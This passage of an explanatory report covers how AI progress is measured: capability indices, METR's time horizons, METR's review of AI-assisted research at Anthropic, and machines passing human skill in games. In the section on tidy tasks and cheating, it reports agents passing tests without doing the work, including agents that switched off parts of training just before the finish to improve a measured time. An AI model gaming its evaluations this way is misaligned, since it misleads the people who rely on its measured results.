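The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores differ slightly between editions of the index.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
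| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. These figures suggest that growth in the index sped up once, around 2024, and then stayed fairly steady.

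Ho and colleagues found the same change in their own data. In April 2024, the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69, making progress 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no change of speed, it falsely detected a change in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. For the first three, a single straight line since 2023 predicted worse than two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and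 improved two to three times as fast.

This is better evidence of a speed-up than one detected break. But the three measures aren't independent, because they all rely heavily on mathematics or programming. Epoch AI found that several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate. They also can't show which change caused the speed-up, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

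### What a single index hides

The WeirdML index showed no speed-up. In this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

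Researchers have fitted separate indices for only a few subjects. Epoch AI wants to add more indices outside mathematics and programming, but it needs benchmarks that cover many generations of models. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The mathematics index can show whether progress in mathematics sped up or slowed down, but not whether mathematics improves faster than other abilities. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on this scale too, so the gain between them is 20 points on both indices by definition. To compare progress in mathematics with progress in memory, for example, researchers would need a common unit, such as the percentage of people a model outperforms.

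A single score also hides differences between companies' models, such as Claude's relative weakness at vision. In the analysis by Ho and colleagues, Google's Gemini models did better on a benchmark that used images than their overall ability predicted. The score also depends on which tests are included. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence even if the questions stayed the same.

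The index has no natural zero, and it has no mark for human ability because the analysis includes only machines. Researchers could add people who had taken several of the tests, but a single number would describe them badly. The method assumes that scores fall gradually from easy tests to hard ones, as machines' scores do, while most adults would do well on WinoGrande and get nothing right on FrontierMath.

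Equal gains in points represent equal gains in ability only if scores follow this particular S-curve. A different assumption could stretch or compress the top of the scale. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore means that the yearly gain in index points has doubled. Ho and colleagues give the units some practical meaning by comparing them with time horizons, and the two track each other fairly closely. On that comparison, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

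### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms (a factor of 3) account for about 45% of this growth, spending (2.5) for 38% and better hardware (1.5) for 17%.

Growth in spending is the hardest of the three factors to sustain. At 2.5 times a year, spending would grow almost a hundredfold in five years. If it stayed at its present level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues note that computation per dollar has improved at about the present rate for six decades, while the figure for spending covers roughly one decade.

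Algorithmic progress is the least certain factor. The threefold estimate goes back to researchers who measured how much less compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Ho and colleagues instead studied language models and estimated a sixfold improvement each year.

To get this figure, they first measured how much ability extra training compute adds when the training recipe stays the same. Across three families of Meta's open Llama models, with four sizes in each, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units of ability on average. They then subtracted the part of the leading models' yearly gain that came from larger training runs, which left 0.297 units a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

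The result depends heavily on the choice of Llama family. Llama 2 gave a fourfold yearly improvement and Llama 3.1 gave a twentyfold one. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. Combined with the figures for hardware and spending, that range would mean effective compute grows between fourfold and almost 190-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues describe their own tenfold figure as at the lower end of published estimates.

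The sixfold figure is also a remainder, so it includes every improvement that didn't come from a larger training run. Better data counts as algorithmic progress on this method. So does using more inference compute, even though someone has to pay for it each time the model answers. The estimate still helps explain past gains. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, which by the Llama measurements would add 0.23 units a year. Larger runs would then explain less than half of the 0.55 units gained each year.

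### Running out of text, and research that gets harder

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The corrected Chinchilla formula shows roughly how much this limit would add to a model's loss. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and limited data added 0.075 to its loss. With 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.011. Developers would therefore remove most of the loss due to limited data before they ran out of text. But this estimate applies the formula to more than 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and it assumes that the last trillion tokens are as good as the first.

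Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of human text fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own attempts, in simulations and in the real world. That should work best in subjects with checkable answers, so the shortage could widen those subjects' lead over others.

Progress may also slow because discoveries become harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. If AI research follows the same pattern, algorithms will keep improving at the present rate only if the research effort keeps growing.

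Chips kept improving for decades while research productivity fell, because companies hired more researchers. AI developers may be able to increase their research effort without hiring, if their models can do part of the research. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If better models make research 1.3 times as fast after each doubling, the second doubling takes almost 14 months and the third 16, so progress slows even though AI helps more every year. If better models make research twice as fast after each doubling, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7.

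In the faster case, the intervals between doublings keep shrinking, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which no physical system can sustain. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually slows long before that point and follows an S-curve. They say it is unknown at what point AI research would slow down.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

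Until the autumn of 2026, most public evidence about AI's help with AI research came from code counts and people's opinions of their own work. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate this benefit.

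Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its developers produced eight times as much code as before coding agents existed. According to The Decoder, the company thought this overstated the real gain, and the median employee in a March survey estimated a fourfold increase in output. Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic models, eight times as much code implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even a correct figure for researchers' output wouldn't show how much faster the models were improving. That spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

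METR then examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes METR's findings at length, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews, though Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics.

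The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from this and other evidence that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

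Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That would fit the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed no second speed-up of this size by September 2026. The index also follows the best model from any company, so one company can accelerate by catching up without changing the overall trend much.

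#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR called uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

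Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. The two figures could both be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 46% of the work and the other 54% took as long as before, they would do the work as a whole only about 1.7 times as fast.

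Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant. According to CNA, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. METR also saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation as it got more detailed information.

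#### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that members of METR's team disagreed. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free access to their models.

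METR also gave several reasons its estimate might be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Because the index concentrates on checkable tasks, the investigation also does not establish whether other abilities sped up.

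Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

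Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

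On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify those future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects from them.

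## The length of tasks that machines complete, by domain

METR's time horizon is expressed in human working time, which has an everyday meaning that points on a capability index lack. Researchers can apply it to any work they can time, so it is one of the few scales for comparing programming with mathematics or driving.

### From working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person no more than 30 seconds. Most of the rest were self-contained jobs in software and related fields that take a person between a minute and 30 hours.

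METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the machine. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

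Next, METR connects the model to software tools and runs it six times on each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks have success criteria that a program can check, and people review runs that look like cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. p is an ordinary logistic function of the logarithm of t.

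Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 12 minutes and 20% of those that take 20 hours. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, so they are even halfway between those lengths on a logarithmic scale. Twenty hours is 100 times as long as 12 minutes, so the halfway point is 10 times as long, or 2 hours. The model's 50% horizon is therefore 2 hours, ten times its 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The table compares it with a second invented model whose success rate falls more steeply.

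| Human working time | First model (b = 0.6) | Second model (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 48 minutes | 63% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 20% | 3% |

Both models have a 50% horizon of 2 hours, but the second is much more reliable on short tasks and has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes.

Real models can look like the first one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap is larger because a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and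 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Abilities are therefore uneven even within software, and the horizon averages over them.

### Seven months, four months or three

In 2019, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the length of tasks that later models could complete, after enlarging its test set to 228 tasks.

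| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that March, so its later figures differ somewhat. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

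How fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting date and on the tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The old and new task sets give similar doubling times since 2019, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. For the later periods, changing the tasks made progress look about 20% faster. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A month's difference between two published doubling times may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models,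 but both task sets show faster growth since 2024.

Whether the faster growth will last is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January data as growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget only while it is a small part of that budget. METR saw no slowdown in its data but considers it pointless to use the data to estimate a ceiling, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential whether the ceiling is near or far.

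### Computer use, science, video and driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the time horizons themselves differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

In preliminary results from 2025, the largest gap was in operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. The horizon for this was about 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, mathematics contests, difficult science questions, self-driving and questions about videos, which were all roughly similar. Epoch AI describes the test behind that figure, OSWorld, as a set of simple tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed around 73% of them, and the best systems of the time completed a little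 over 40%. By contrast, machines could quickly find facts in texts that would take most people days to read.

If two domains improve at the same rate, the weaker one reaches each level after a fixed delay. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so computer use would reach any given horizon a little over two years after software if the doubling time is four months, and nearly four years after if it is seven months. Even with equal growth rates on this scale, machines would still reach the human level in different kinds of work years apart.

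But the evidence for equal growth rates is limited. All the tests had answers that were easy to mark, so they couldn't show whether judgement improves as fast as mathematics. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a reason to expect different rates. Products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, but wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels. AI might likewise improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. This is only an analogy, but it shows why a trend in software is weak evidence about other work.

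An hour also means different things in different domains. In an hour of debugging, each repair may reveal the next problem, while a question about an hour-long video may concern a single scene. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius. This problem is especially serious when comparing domains, because doubling the length of a video and doubling the length of a programming task may add very different amounts of difficulty. Comparing delays is safer, since a developer can observe which kind of work machines manage first without knowing how much difficulty each doubling adds.

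### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covered publicly available models and abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks as well as the much longer ones. The new tasks included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, the tests of judgement on which models did badly.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work. He thought researchers needed to do much more before they could fully understand it.

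The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper mentions both the rapid improvement and the difficulty of measuring it. Lee had described one cause of that difficulty in April. Once a model completes the longest tasks, researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

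Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Open-ended tasks add the cost of expert judges. Having METR's staff read every proposed evaluation costs more than having a program check code.

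### How far the human times can be trusted

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the original study's data on human completion times are too poor to support the trend. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness, but also paid bonuses for success and speed. He adds that about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, which models might have seen in training.

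Some of these problems affect the estimated horizon lengths more than their growth rate. If every person took twice as long as necessary, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by accounting for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error as large as the typical difference between people, affecting all tasks in the same direction, made horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

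METR's average also leaves out people who tried and failed. A task that several people fail before one finishes it in two hours is presumably harder than one that everybody finishes in two hours. When ErnestScribbler counted failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. He couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short, which could distort the doubling time. His reanalysis is a good answer to the complaint that the human times are noisy, but it doesn't address the concern that newer models may have memorised more of the public solutions, which would make progress look faster than it was.

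Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success rate because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. Models that had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

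### Tidy tasks and cheating

Real work is usually less tidy than METR's tasks. A programmer may have to find out what a customer wants, share a limited budget, or avoid an irreversible mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored each of their longer tasks on 16 signs of this messiness. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin points out that no model in the original study completed more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks.

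The lower success rate doesn't show that progress on messy work is slower. Second Thoughts notes that the trend was fairly consistent between tidier and messier tasks, but none of the tasks was very messy, so the result is weak evidence about research or management. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. METR also says its times are those of a new employee or contractor, since the people it pays don't know the project. Someone who works on the code every day could finish sooner, so a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that person's work.

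Horizons also depend on how METR treats cheating, where a model passes the test without doing the task. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them. Suppose a model passes half of the 16-hour tasks, but reviewers find that a fifth of those successes were cheats. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 40%. On a curve as shallow as the first model's in the invented example, the 50% point would then fall from 16 hours to about 8.

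Reviewers can also be too strict, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. In one clear case, reported by The Decoder, agents in METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model switched off parts of the training just before the finish. This improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice. If newer models look for such shortcuts more often, part of the trend depends on how many the reviewers find.

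### Research inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares the benchmark with AI companies' records of their own researchers' work. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Estimates for newer models, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

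Part of the gap arises because METR used people who were new to a project. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. A three- to fourfold gap would remain, which messier tasks could plausibly explain. More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart.

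OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives rough horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
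| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon doubles about every five months at 50% success, close to METR's trend, but hardly changes at 80%. The 80% estimates are weak because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, though the October estimate agrees with Naam's. On these figures, agents learned to finish many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Naam's case for slow growth therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose. An 80% rate matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, while 50% may be enough for a researcher who can cheaply run several attempts and discard the failures.

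The internal data have weaknesses too. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Their use of agents was certainly changing, since the median researcher's daily spending on them rose by 62% between September and October. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. Even so, the data come from real tasks and are good evidence that METR's figures overstate how long an agent can work unsupervised in a research company.

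Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did better at communication than at writing code, even though a program can test code but can't tell whether a message to colleagues is clear. This suggests that easily checked work doesn't always come first, but the communication tasks may have been shorter, or people may have judged them more leniently. These rates don't show which kind of work was improving fastest.

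### When no person could finish the task

No point on METR's scale marks the human level. People fail at long tasks too, but METR bases its task times only on their successful attempts and doesn't place people on the same curve. A model with an 8-hour horizon might therefore be more or less reliable on 8-hour tasks than a typical professional. It would probably be faster, though the horizon doesn't measure speed. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

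The time horizon also doesn't measure how many tasks a machine can complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A machine that solved them all overnight would have done something no individual could, but its horizon might still be one hour. METR assigns long times only to work in which later steps depend on what earlier steps revealed.

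The time a person takes to complete a task stops working as a unit for very long tasks. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. That is about 12 doublings from 16 hours, or roughly four years of growth if the horizon kept doubling every four months. Nobody could time a person on a task that long. A team might finish it sooner, but the time would then depend on how well its members divided the work. When none of METR's people completes a task, METR has to estimate the time, which is reasonable if another expert could have finished. A problem that no person could ever finish has no human completion time to estimate.

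METR's cost comparison can avoid this problem because it measures how much a result improves, not whether anyone can finish the task. In the language-model contest, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost people about $2,500, and the best agent it tested gained about 1.5%. A machine that found improvements more cheaply than people at every budget would have no break-even point, which would show an advantage over human researchers. This method works only where a program can measure each improvement, and the estimate of human costs is uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about how much work each step had taken.

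## How long machines took to pass the human range

In several games, machines surpassed the best human players long ago, and the programs can still play each other. If something about the human level held machines back, their progress should have slowed near that level.

### Years from beginner to champion

The research group AI Impacts has compiled histories of machines passing people at particular tasks. The table gives the period in which machines went from a lower human benchmark to an upper one.

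| Task | Period | Years | Lower benchmark | Upper benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 to 1994 | 38 | beginner | the world champion |
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | 49 | beginner | the highest rating of any person |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 | beginner | the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 to 2018 | 20 | beginner | one strong professional |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012 to 2015 | 3 | five untrained people | the better of two trained people |
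| Diabetic eye disease | 1996 to 2016 | 20 | just below eye doctors | about level with eye doctors |

These dates are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television. Part of the evidence that the program played at beginner level is that the demonstration reportedly raised IBM's share price by 15 points. The paper dates the end to 1994, when the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, so the match showed only that Chinook was about as good as he was.

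*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early Go programs, which had no ratings because they seldom played in tournaments. In StarCraft, a real-time war game, the program AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) doesn't treat this as proof that AlphaStar was better than the best player. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

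The three-year crossing in image recognition is the outlier, and its human benchmarks are the least reliable. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its lower benchmark from five volunteers, whose median error was 19%. The upper benchmark, an error of 5.1%, came from the better of two people who had studied the categories. Programs' error fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, and more slowly after that.

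Much of what the trained people had learned was the contest's labels, such as the names of dog breeds. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, cites a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated living things from objects. It found a median accuracy of 99% for people, against 95% for the best program. This suggests that when programs won the contest, they hadn't yet passed people at recognising what was in a picture.

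Graders of diabetic eye disease are scored on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives eye doctors an average of 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A program from 1996 scored 88.4% and 83.5%, and Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson describes this as a crossing of about ten years, though the two programs are 20 years apart. Google's program also falls slightly short of the average doctor on specificity, so it is fairer to call it level with doctors than clearly better.

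The evidence for other tasks is even less complete. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimates that programs took about two decades to pass the human range in backgammon. In the quiz show Jeopardy, programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to surpassing the best one, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, but nobody measured how long they took to reach the weaker champion's level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to add more tasks that became a comparison of the strengths of people and machines instead, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

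The same progress can look slow or sudden depending on the level of human skill from which it is measured. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that they took about six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the best players in the world.

### Chess ratings before and after the crossing

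Chess has the best data because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. The expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

Magnus Carlsen reached a chess rating of 2882 in 2014, still the human record when AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) appeared. The best program in July 2020 was rated 3558. The 676-point gap gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−1.69), or 98%. Carlsen would get about 2 points from 100 games, for example with 4 draws and 96 losses.

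IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't establish who has the higher rating. AI Impacts estimates that machines passed the best human players in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same association's lists and gives the date as 2005.

| Period | Rating of the best program | Points gained per year |
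|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2006 | about 800 to 2902 | 43 |
| 1984 to 2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006 to 2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |

The programs gained more than 600 points after passing the best person. Their yearly gain was a little lower than in the two decades before and a little higher than the average since 1957, so it barely changed by either comparison. The second row is the better comparison because the 1957 figure has no clear source.

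A rating list has no fixed zero, so comparing a list of programs with a list of people requires games between the two groups. An error in matching the lists would change the estimated date when programs passed people, but it would hardly affect the growth rate measured within the programs' list. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

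Faster computers explain only part of the gain in chess engines' strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30% to 50% of the last decade's progress to computation and the rest to better algorithms. The tests used very fast games, so the split may differ in slow ones.

Chess programs may be gaining less from additional hardware alone than they once did. Grace put the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling in 2015. A discussion on a chess programming forum, *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, gives a far lower figure in its title but no source for it. One participant recalls that an earlier version of Stockfish drew so many games against itself that it seemed close to perfect, but a newer version that evaluates positions with a neural network proved measurably stronger.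 Frequent draws between similar programs can therefore make them seem closer to perfect play than they are.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

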